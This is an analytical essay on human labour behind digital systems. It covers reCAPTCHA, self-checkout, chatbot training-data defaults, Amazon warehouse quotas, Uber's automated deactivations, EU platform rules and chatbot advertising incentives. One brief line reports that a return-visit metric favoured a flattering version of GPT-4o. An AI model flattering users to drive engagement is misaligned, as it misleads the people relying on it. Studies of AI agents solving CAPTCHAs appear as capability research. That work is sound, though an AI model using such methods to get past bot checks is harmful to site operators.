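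Suppose one program reads a faded word as "harbour" and the other reads it as "barbour". Maria and another visitor both type "harbour". Their two votes and the first program's half vote make 2.5, so the system accepts "harbour". If both programs had got it wrong, a third person would have had to agree. When the first three people give the same answer and neither program matches it, the word becomes a control word, and their answer is used to check later visitors.

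reCAPTCHA needed only two people to decipher about 68 per cent of words. On 50 old New York Times articles, it got 99.1 per cent of words right, compared with 83.5 per cent for ordinary text-recognition software, and matched the standard that professional transcribers guarantee. In its first year, people deciphered more than 440 million words. By the end of that year they were deciphering 4 million a day, which would otherwise have taken more than 1,500 full-time typists.

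Von Ahn and colleagues saw this as an example of "human computation", the use of people's spare mental effort to solve problems that computers can't yet solve. They had earlier done the same thing with computer games. They also argued that the transcription took visitors no extra time, because the two words took 13.06 seconds on average and a conventional test with seven random letters took 13.51. That is a fair comparison with the tests of the day, but the control word alone would presumably have been quicker, and the other word did nothing to prove that the visitor was human.

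Some people liked helping to preserve old books, and websites that switched to reCAPTCHA typically got fewer complaints. Google announced in *Teaching computers to read* (2009) that it had bought the company, and the work changed afterwards. In 2012 Google started using pictures from Street View, its collection of roadside photographs, in the tests. In 2014 it introduced a version with a box to tick, followed by a picture test for anyone the software could not confidently classify as human.

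### What the tests cost and whether they still work

For *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) added reCAPTCHAv2 to an account page at the University of California, Irvine, for 13 months. They timed 3,625 people, mostly students, who did not know about the study. Ticking the box took 1.85 seconds on average, and the picture test took 10.4 seconds.

The researchers used these times and older figures for typed words to estimate that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. The estimate assumes 100 million tests a day for the whole period, a figure from 2010. About 60 per cent of the hours come from the typed-word version, which Google dropped in 2014, although the paper's introduction attributes the whole total to the newer version. If the same 100 million people had done one test a day, each would have spent about eight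 hours over fourteen years, worth a little over $4 a year at the same wage.

Searles and colleagues conclude that the "true purpose" of the newer version of reCAPTCHA is to collect free image labels and tracking cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a browser. They argue that researchers had already beaten picture tests before Google adopted them, and that the labels and cookies are both valuable. This is weak evidence of intent, since a company may keep an imperfect test because it still stops the simplest bots. Their estimate that the cookies were worth $888 billion is also far too high, because it counts a new cookie at its full lifetime value for every test taken.

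Google has since narrowed what it may do with reCAPTCHA data. According to Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, since 2 April 2026 Google has handled this data on behalf of the websites that use reCAPTCHA, and only to run the service and keep it secure. If this limit covers people's answers to picture tests, Google can no longer use those answers as labels for its other products.

CAPTCHAs have also become worse at telling people from machines. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people got 50 to 85 per cent of answers right, depending on the test, and that published bots written to solve the tests did substantially better. *COGNITION* (2025) found that general AI models solved 42 per cent of tests at the first attempt, but less than 20 per cent of some kinds, such as counting dice.

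In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt ten kinds of test by clicking and dragging. On plain pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 per cent, GPT-5.4 solved 70 per cent and the weakest model solved 9 per cent. Success rates fell on cluttered pages, and fell again when the software also checked that the clicks and drags were a believable route to the answer. Developers have since released stronger models, but the researchers used a simulator without the full range of bot detection that commercial services run in the background.

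Von Ahn's scheme depended on people being able to read text that machines couldn't. This difference kept bots out and made the transcriptions useful, so the tests lose both functions as machines get better at reading.

### Heteromation and the self-checkout

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use the word "heteromation" for systems that rely on cheap or unpaid human work. The term covers reCAPTCHA and many other systems. In *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, they note that people accept some of this work as part of being a "user". Automation was supposed to take people out of the system, but in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they argue that newer technologies bring them back in by pushing critical tasks onto the end user.

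In *Automation and Heteromation*, Nardi and Ekbia (2017) list examples of heteromation that include writing customer reviews, answering questions on forums, playing some computer games and scanning one's own groceries. They say some people are "seduced" into this work and others are forced. In *Algorithmic Authority*, Lustig (2015) says that when the work is unpaid, the reward is usually emotional, such as feeling useful. She adds that heteromation differs from ordinary underpaid work because software organises the people and processes what they produce.

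The list is very broad. It includes restaurant reviewers, who may simply want to warn others about a bad meal, and volunteers on science projects, who want the science to get done. Calling both groups unpaid workers implies that a company gains from what they do, but not that they lose by it. The term "heteromation" also covers badly paid online piecework, which Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, treat as the hidden basis of AI.

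Self-checkout is a second example, in which the work is easy to see. The customer finds the barcode, scans it and packs the bag, as a cashier used to do. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Automation* that the machine has moved most of this work from a paid employee to an unpaid customer rather than automating it. By one industry measure, 96 per cent of American grocery stores now have such machines, which handle 29 per cent of grocery transactions.

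Shops shifted work from staff to customers before computing products did. Grocery clerks used to fetch and pack everything on a customer's list, until the Piggly Wiggly chain opened a store in 1916 where people took goods off the shelves themselves. Few shoppers today would call that unpaid labour, perhaps because they like choosing their own groceries.

Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers about how self-checkout had changed their jobs. The cashiers now watched several customers at once, fixed errors and looked out for theft, which often set them against the people they were serving. Work on the ordinary tills also got harder, because customers with a few simple items had gone to the machines. Target, Walmart and Dollar General have cut back on self-checkout, often citing losses and theft.

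*Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* (2024) describes self-checkout as an "inverted assistance of humans to machines" and argues that this help is a permanent part of such systems, not a temporary repair. This idea resembles Licklider's "humanly extended machines". But scanning groceries also helps the shopper get home, whereas reCAPTCHA's second word had nothing to do with what the visitor wanted.

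### Is a free service fair payment?

Companies can reply that users get something in return. A court considered this argument in a case brought by Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had typed two words to open a Gmail account in 2014. She sued Google for using the second word without telling her why, and argued that it was getting free labour for its books and maps, and for paying clients such as the New York Times.

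Judge Corley dismissed *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (2016), holding that no reasonable consumer would expect payment for a few seconds' typing and that Google's profit was not the same as a loss to the user. Users also got a free email account, and their transcriptions improved other free services. Rojas-Lozano had not claimed that she would have refused to do the typing if she had known that Google profited from it. The law professor Eric Goldman agreed with the ruling in *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), writing that unequal gains online don't always call for compensation.

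This reasoning seems right for one person typing one word. It is weaker for people who met reCAPTCHA elsewhere. Someone buying a ticket from Ticketmaster did the same work for Google and got no email account, though they did get a site with fewer bots buying up the tickets. Whether the total time users spend matters is more a political question than a legal one, because a judge who weighs a few seconds against a free account will reach the same answer every time, however many billions of seconds the company collects.

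Scholars also disagree about whether "labour" is the right word. Avanesi and Teurlings (2022), in *"I'm Not a Robot," or am I?*, explain that some see internet users as unpaid workers, while others see them as an audience that websites rent out to advertisers. They think reCAPTCHA began as a way to collect small pieces of work and became a way to track people. On that view, Maria was working when she typed "harbour", but the man who lets videos play for forty minutes is not.

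### From a typed message to a training set

Chatbot users supply real requests and their reactions to the answers, which companies now need more than transcribed words. Suppose Priya asks a chatbot to write to her landlord about a damp wall. The first draft is stiff and gets a date wrong. She points this out, gets a better draft and sends the letter.

The company first logs the conversation with details such as the account and model version. If it wants to train on the chat, it checks whether Priya's settings and account type allow this. It then filters the remaining conversations, as Meta did with those of its AI characters.

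The company next finds out which replies were good. Priya may have pressed a thumbs-down button, but her complaint about the date is more informative because it identifies the error. Paid annotators may add their own judgements. The company can then train the chatbot to imitate the better draft, or use the pair of drafts to train a reward model.

Unlike typing the second word in a reCAPTCHA, Priya's correction was useful to her straight away. She would have typed it even if the company had thrown the conversation away. Using it for training takes no extra effort from her, so the main objections are about privacy and who profits. A letter about a damp wall can include her address, details of her health and her quarrel with the landlord. If she deletes the chat, the company can leave it out of future training, but can't easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

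### Default settings and how to refuse

Most of the large companies treat consumers and businesses differently. The table gives their positions at the end of 2025.

| Company | Consumer chats | How a consumer refuses | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Training on by default | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone"; OpenAI introduced an opt-out in April 2023 | Off by default; for developers, since March 2023 |
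| Anthropic (Claude) | Training allowed unless the user declines, since autumn 2025 | Switch off the setting in the sign-up notice or the privacy menu | Excluded from the 2025 change |
| Google (Gemini) | On by default for adults | Switch off "Keep Activity", as Google renamed the setting in September 2025 | No training on Workspace customers' data without permission |

Anthropic had not trained on consumer chats unless people gave permission, for instance by sending feedback. In August 2025 it asked existing users to choose whether to allow training, and gave them until October. The notice had a large "Accept" button above a smaller training switch that was already on. People who left it on also let the company keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Meta gave Americans no comparable switch for its assistant, although Europeans could object.

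Opting out of training takes a minute for someone who knows where to look, but switching off Google's setting also stops Gemini from saving the user's chat history. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates a reply in it.

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT Plus subscribers' chats by default, even though they pay every month. This weakens the argument that people give up their data in exchange for a free service. Business customers get much the same chatbot without that default, so companies can evidently offer it on other terms. Businesses have lawyers and trade secrets to protect, and they would take their money elsewhere. Individual users have less bargaining power and may not know about the default.

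Companies don't routinely publish the share of users who opt out of having their data used for training, so it is unclear how many know they can. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users for a study published in 2024 and found that many misunderstood how the systems handled their data, and that manipulative design made the risks harder to understand. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but research on defaults suggests that most people leave such settings alone. In a 2002 experiment by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 48 per cent of people agreed to hear about further surveys when they had to tick a box to accept, compared with 96 per cent when they had to tick a box to refuse. The wording changed along with the default, so the default may not explain the whole gap, but a company still can't treat an unchanged setting as proof of consent.

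### Should companies pay for data?

In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two colleagues proposed treating data as labour and paying people for producing it. Companies currently treat it as a free by-product of using their services. Payment would give people a reason to supply better data, and would share out some of the income if AI replaced other work. Since no individual can negotiate with Google, supporters want something like trade unions, which would bargain on members' behalf and could withhold members' data.

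Eric Posner and Weyl suggested in their book *Radical Markets*, from the same year, that a family of four might eventually earn more than $20,000 a year this way. Their projection assumes that AI becomes a large industry and pays data suppliers much as other industries pay workers. Searles's estimate for typing and clicking is far lower, at $4 a year, but it covers only one small kind of work.

The usual objection is that one person's data is worth almost nothing at the margin. In Chai's results, each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. If that held between 1 million and 10 million examples, each of the extra 9 million added about a millionth of a point on average. The next 11 points would take another 90 million examples, so each of those would add a tenth as much.

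An AI company would lose little if one user stopped supplying data, but it would lose a lot if everyone did. The first million examples are worth a lot, and no single person supplied them. Paying each person only what the last example is worth would leave nearly all the gains with the company, which is why supporters of paying users for data want collective bargaining. Posner and Weyl also argue that the value of extra data doesn't always shrink, because enough of it can allow a system to do a new and harder task. Some people's data is also scarcer. A chatbot company probably has far fewer corrections from specialists in rare diseases than letters to landlords.

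Paying users by the message would give them a reason to send junk, and companies would have to spend money catching them. A data union would need enough members to influence companies, but each member would lose a useful chatbot during a strike and could expect only a small cheque afterwards. For most users, a training setting that is off by default would be simpler and probably worth more than the money.

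## Workers directed by software

Someone who dislikes a website's CAPTCHA can usually go elsewhere, but a warehouse worker who dislikes the software she works with may have to give up her wages to avoid it. Algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, is best known from taxi and delivery apps, but ordinary firms use it too. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about it. According to the OECD's 2025 report on the survey, 90 per cent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

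The OECD's definition is broad and includes fairly harmless software for planning shifts. The OECD asked managers about the tools but did not ask the people they managed. Most managers thought the tools improved their own decisions. Nearly two-thirds also had some concern, such as not knowing who was accountable for a mistake or being unable to follow the software's logic.

### From a forecast to a written warning

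Amazon's American warehouses are the best-documented case, largely because of *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. Nearly 500 workers sent the committee accounts of their experiences, and staff interviewed 135 people. Practices differ between buildings, so the work shift described here combines details from several.

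Joanna is a picker. Robots bring tall shelving units to her station, and she takes out the items that customers have ordered. Her pace depends on demand, which manufacturers express as "takt time":

takt time = working time available ÷ items needed

If Joanna's station has nine working hours, or 32,400 seconds, and orders require 3,240 items from it, the takt time (the time available per item) is 10 seconds, which works out to 360 items an hour. These figures are invented, but pickers told the committee about targets of 350 to 450 items an hour. Amazon's central systems set each building's daily goals. Local managers can miss a goal, but they must explain why to their superiors.

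The software then assigns Joanna an item to take. She cannot choose the order of the work, though a manager can move her to another job. In some buildings, workers rotate between jobs to rest their muscles.

A timer on each worker's screen restarts whenever they scan an item, and they can't pause it. One worker told the committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less per item over the whole shift, including time he spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a broken machine.

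The scans also produce a rating. One worker received a message that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour and ranked 8th out of 63. Amazon says in its reply to the report that it bases its expectations on what each team achieves in a given week, so it asks only for what most people already do. This rules out absurd targets, but if workers speed up because they fear a warning, the pace expected of their colleagues can rise too.

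Managers have the most power to override the software over penalties. At Amazon, automated systems start the disciplinary process, and the slowest 5 per cent of workers may face it. In 2020 only people working at half the expected rate or less could face it, and Amazon says few are dismissed. The company also tracks "unknown idle time". In December 2023, a worker with 48 minutes of it explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

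Managers who want to be lenient are also under pressure. One told the committee that her superiors judged her by her team's results and expected her to audit the slowest workers. Workers still faced pressure when Amazon paused automatic discipline for slow work early in the pandemic. An internal team noticed that managers gave more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety.

Sociologists had described similar arrangements long before these systems existed. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews this research, including Richard Edwards's idea of "technical control", in which employers build the pace of work into the machinery so that supervisors do not have to keep demanding it. It also covers Michael Burawoy's study of a machine shop where workers treated beating their quotas as a game. The workers enjoyed the game, and by playing it they went along with the employer's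 demands.

Amazon has put games on many workstation screens, and workers advance in them by working faster. According to an internal auditing system that a manager showed the committee, workers who used the games became 20 per cent more productive over time. Amazon says the games are voluntary and denies that they are meant to speed people up. The auditing system is better evidence of their purpose than the denial, because it included an instruction for managers to check that the games were switched on. One worker said the games relieved the monotony but had taken a serious toll on her body.

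### Does the pace injure people?

The committee found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. In each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as warehouse workers at other companies. The second gap is wider because the industry average includes Amazon's warehouses, which make up a large part of it. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with those of employers that have more than 1,000 staff.

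Amazon's internal studies are more useful for isolating the effect of pace than comparisons between companies, whose buildings and work also differ. In 2020 a team working on Project Soteria examined two temporary pandemic policies, a pause in discipline for slow work and extra time off. The team found that both lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concerns about productivity and deliveries. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, so the study may have overstated the effect of the policies.

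A 2021 study, Project Elderwand, estimated that pickers could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of back injury rose, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, on Senator Sanders's website. Amazon did not adopt this limit, which a picker would reach in about four hours and twenty minutes at 450 picks an hour, the highest target that workers reported.

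Amazon says that Soteria was an inaccurate paper that it never used, and that its own economists found the method flawed. It describes Elderwand as a trial of forced breaks that did not work. It also points to a case in Washington state in which a judge heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling was upheld on appeal. This is a serious point in Amazon's favour, although the ruling does not show that the pace was safe.

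Amazon's other main argument is weaker. From 2019 to 2023, its rate of recorded injuries fell by 28 per cent and its rate of injuries that caused people to miss work fell by 75 per cent, while deliveries got faster. But Amazon says deliveries got faster because it moved goods closer to customers, not because it pushed people harder. If so, the trend is weak evidence of what happens to injury rates when pickers have to work faster.

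Amazon could settle much of this by releasing its injury records with data on each worker's pace. It gave the committee 285 documents in eighteen months, and the committee says few of them answered its questions about tracking, quotas and internal studies. The committee had to rely heavily on workers who came forward, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to do so.

### Pay and dismissal on Uber

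Uber used to pay drivers at fairly predictable rates for time and distance. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) compares British drivers' records from before and after the switch. Average hourly pay was lower in real terms in the year after the switch, and pay became much harder to predict. In some months, drivers spent more time waiting for trips than carrying passengers.

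Uber's median take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. The average take rate per trip can understate Uber's share of total fares, because Uber took larger shares of the more expensive trips. For example, a driver might make ten £8 trips, with Uber keeping 20 per cent of each fare, and one £40 trip, with Uber keeping half. The average take rate per trip would be about 23 per cent, but Uber would keep £36 of the £120 in fares, or 30 per cent.

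The study has no comparison group, so changes in the number of drivers or passengers may explain some of the fall in pay. *FairFare* (2025) found a similar overall take rate of 30 per cent in American records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Organisers campaigning for a new law recruited these drivers, who may therefore not be typical. Neither study can show what Uber built its pricing algorithm to maximise.

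For some years, Uber's software could also dismiss drivers without anyone checking. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million for violations between 2018 and 2022, after a complaint by more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that Uber had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human involvement. Low ratings could lead to a permanent ban, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reported that Uber plans to appeal, and that the company said it had dropped these policies years ago and now has people review such decisions.

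Software that penalizes workers automatically makes mistakes when it lacks the relevant facts. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes this case and a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing.

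### Reverse centaurs and moral crumple zones

Chess players call a person who plays with a computer's help a "centaur", because a human head directs a powerful body. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls the opposite arrangement a "reverse centaur", in which the machine is the head and the person supplies the hands or eyes it lacks. One of his examples is the Amazon delivery driver, whose van has cameras that monitor where the driver looks. The idea is close to Licklider's "humanly extended machines", but Doctorow puts more emphasis on who chose the arrangement. People who decide for themselves when to use a tool tend to be centaurs, while reverse centaurs usually have the tool imposed on them by an employer who wants more work from fewer people.

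Doctorow also warns about jobs that consist of checking a machine's output. If a hospital dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest quickly approve an AI system's readings, the remaining radiologists will miss some of its errors and take the blame for them.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators although the control room had given them misleading information.

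A later crash shows how hard it can be to assign blame. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always drove correctly, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs.

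### When AI assistance helps

Software that advises workers can make their jobs better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support workers at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers, and workers could edit or ignore them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer of the newer workers quit.

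In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave half of 453 professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks such as press releases. Those with access took 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. They also enjoyed the tasks more. The experiment used a model that is now very old, so current gains may be quite different.

In each case workers could reject the software's suggestions, which is the main difference from Joanna's timer. But an employer can still put more pressure on workers by raising the quota once everyone has the assistant. The support company's assistant had also learned from the conversations of the company's best workers, who gained little from it and received no extra pay for the use of their chats.

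### Training AI agents and working for them

Companies have long paid people to produce training data in small pieces. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers label pictures or transcribe receipts for a few cents per task. Kotaro Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers and reported in 2018 that the median worker earned about $2 an hour, partly because of unpaid time spent searching for tasks or doing work that the customer rejected. Customers don't have to pay for work they reject, so workers have very little power to override a bad decision.

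Some employers now collect training data from their own staff. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, in order to train AI agents on how people use computers. Meta said it would not use the recordings to assess performance. Unlike chatbot users, employees are paid for their time, but they may be helping to automate their own jobs and cannot easily refuse.

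Employers have also begun to expect staff to use AI. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees in April 2025 that using it was a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Later that year, Meta told staff that it would consider "AI-driven impact" in their 2026 reviews, according to Business Insider. A target based on impact is sensible if managers can measure impact, but the amount of use is a poor proxy for good work because an employee can meet a usage target by giving a chatbot pointless tasks.

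AI agents can also hire people directly, at least in principle. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents post physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel, and pay people to do them. It attracted much publicity and soon advertised tens of thousands of sign-ups, but that figure does not show how many people found work. A Wired reporter who offered his services that month earned nothing in two days, and the tasks he found were mostly publicity for AI start-ups. Pulak Mehta examined 303 tasks on the site and traced 99 of them to the software channels that agents use. People can use those channels too, so at most about a third of the tasks came from agents, and some of those may not have been completed.

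### What the EU requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates companies that organise work through apps and websites. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are entitled to protections such as the minimum wage and sick pay.

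Other rules cover algorithmic management, and most of them protect self-employed people as well:

- Platforms must tell workers which data their automated systems use, which factors matter most and what can get an account suspended.
- They may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while people are not working or offering to work.
- A human must take any decision to suspend or close an account.
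- Workers can demand an explanation of an automated decision and a written reply to a request for review within two weeks.

A platform could satisfy the rule on human decisions by paying someone to click "confirm" all day, which would create a moral crumple zone. To guard against this, the directive requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have the training and authority to override them. It also protects these people from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. Joanna's manager would benefit from similar protection, but the directive covers only digital labour platforms, not ordinary warehouses.

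Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws.

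About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. In most member states they still lack the directive's full protection, but the EU's general data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. The Dutch authority fined Uber under that law six years after the French drivers first complained.

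## Whether revenue rewards time spent

An employer pays for workers' time and usually wants each task to take less of it. A company that offers a chatbot to the public may gain or lose when people spend more time using it, depending on how the company makes money.

### What one more message is worth

Every reply uses computing time that the company has to pay for. Its profit from one user in a month is roughly:

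profit = S + (a + p − c) × m

Here S is the monthly subscription fee and m is the number of messages the user sends. For each message, a is the average advertising revenue, p is the price the user pays and c is the cost of replying. For most services, some of these are zero.

Suppose Priya sends 300 messages a month and each reply costs half a cent. The figures are invented.

| How the company makes money | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Effect of one more message |
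|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads earning 0.8 cents a message | $2.40 | $1.50 | $0.90 | +0.3 cents |
| Flat subscription of $20 | $20.00 | $1.50 | $18.50 | −0.5 cents |
| Charge of 1 cent a message | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | +0.5 cents |
| Free, financed by investors | $0 | $1.50 | −$1.50 | −0.5 cents |

Under a flat subscription, the most profitable customer in any month is one who pays and never logs in. Heavy users can cost more than they pay. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected, and Anthropic put weekly usage limits on Claude subscribers later that year.

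But a subscriber who never logs in will probably cancel. If r is the chance that Priya renews each month, she stays for 1/(1 − r) months on average, and the company earns:

lifetime profit = (S − c × m) / (1 − r)

With a 90 per cent chance of renewal, she stays ten months and brings in $185 in profit. If the company gets her to send 600 messages a month, its monthly profit falls to $17. But if the extra use also raises her chance of renewing to 95 per cent, she stays twenty months and brings in $340. Even a rise to 91 per cent would more than pay for the extra messages. A flat subscription can therefore reward heavier use quite strongly if that use makes people more likely to renew. If it doesn't, the company loses $15 over the ten months.

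Investors who fund a free product are betting on later profits, and they often judge its prospects by the number of active users. Priya's first message of the week makes her a weekly active user. Her next fifty messages that week add nothing to the count and cost the company 25 cents. The company therefore has a reason to bring her back every week but no direct reason to prolong her sessions, unless long sessions help form the habit of returning.

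### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company includes among its principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promises that ads will not influence answers, that they will be labelled and kept separate, and that advertisers will not see conversations. For the test, it ruled out ads near health, mental health or politics, and ads to anyone it believes to be under 18.

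ChatGPT picks ads using the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and ads they have responded to, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that reads the chat and suggests suitable ads, separately from the system that writes the reply. People on the free plan can refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages a day. The formula predicts this lower limit, because a free message without ads costs OpenAI money and earns it nothing.

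In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, based on recent revenue. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this was about a dollar a year for each of them, although many never saw an ad. Someone on a $20-a-month plan pays that much in a day and a half. Advertising was still a small part of the business, as OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, but its share may grow. The Daily Upside reports that in April the company expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

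In most of these campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. That weakens the link between time spent and revenue, because one question about mattresses may earn more than two hours of chat about a novel. This gives OpenAI more reason to get people shopping in ChatGPT than to keep them talking. Under OpenAI's own rules, a long conversation about depression should bring in no advertising revenue. It could still do so indirectly if the person comes back more often and later asks about something to buy.

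The promise of independent answers also has a limit. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a person clicks on an ad and then chats with an agent sponsored by a business, which will want the agent to sell things.

### Google, Meta and the user counts

Google extended the ads in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. In October 2026 it expanded ads in AI Mode, a version of Search that works like a chatbot, beyond the United States for the first time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*). Growth in Search revenue had slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third. One reason Google gave was that AI Mode brought in less money (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization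 Weighed On Search Growth*), so a longer conversation with a search engine evidently does not yet earn Google more than a quick search.

The Gemini app, Google's main chatbot, is closer to the case of free growth. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads there (Fortune, 2026). In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the app had passed a billion users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

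OpenAI has a similar reason to care about its user count. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) describes pressure on the company to justify its $852 billion valuation. 문 (2026) reported in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* that ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users at the end of July, about seven months later than OpenAI's internal target. Somebody who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as much towards that total as somebody who talks to it all evening.

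Meta can earn money from a chat without showing an ad in it. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads and posts for them on Facebook and Instagram, although it initially left out the EU, Britain and South Korea. Someone who asks about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics this way. Further messages about hiking probably become less valuable quickly, since Meta needs to learn of the interest only once.

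People see more ads when they spend an extra minute in a feed, and that minute costs the company very little, so the incentive to increase time spent is much more direct. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors as good news that better recommendations had increased time spent by 5 per cent on Facebook and 6 per cent on Instagram in a single quarter.

### What the companies say they optimise for

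OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It adds, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." But OpenAI also tracks return visits, a measure that favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o, and its later promise about time spent does not cover that measure.

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. The rules forbid a model to pursue revenue or extra sales for OpenAI as a goal in itself. They also discourage behaviour that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

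Anthropic's equivalent for Claude, which it calls a constitution, says the model should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. We go back to such a friend because they do us good, not out of compulsion. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can supply it. But if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, Claude should help with that instead.

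Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads, partly because advertising would give the company a reason to increase the time people spend using Claude. Anthropic sells subscriptions and charges developers by use, so it was giving up possible income that it did not depend on. It still has a financial incentive to get subscribers to renew.

These documents are good evidence of what companies say they intend. But they mostly cover what a model should do in a conversation, and a company can follow them while judging its product managers by how many people use the product each day.

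### Whether practice matches

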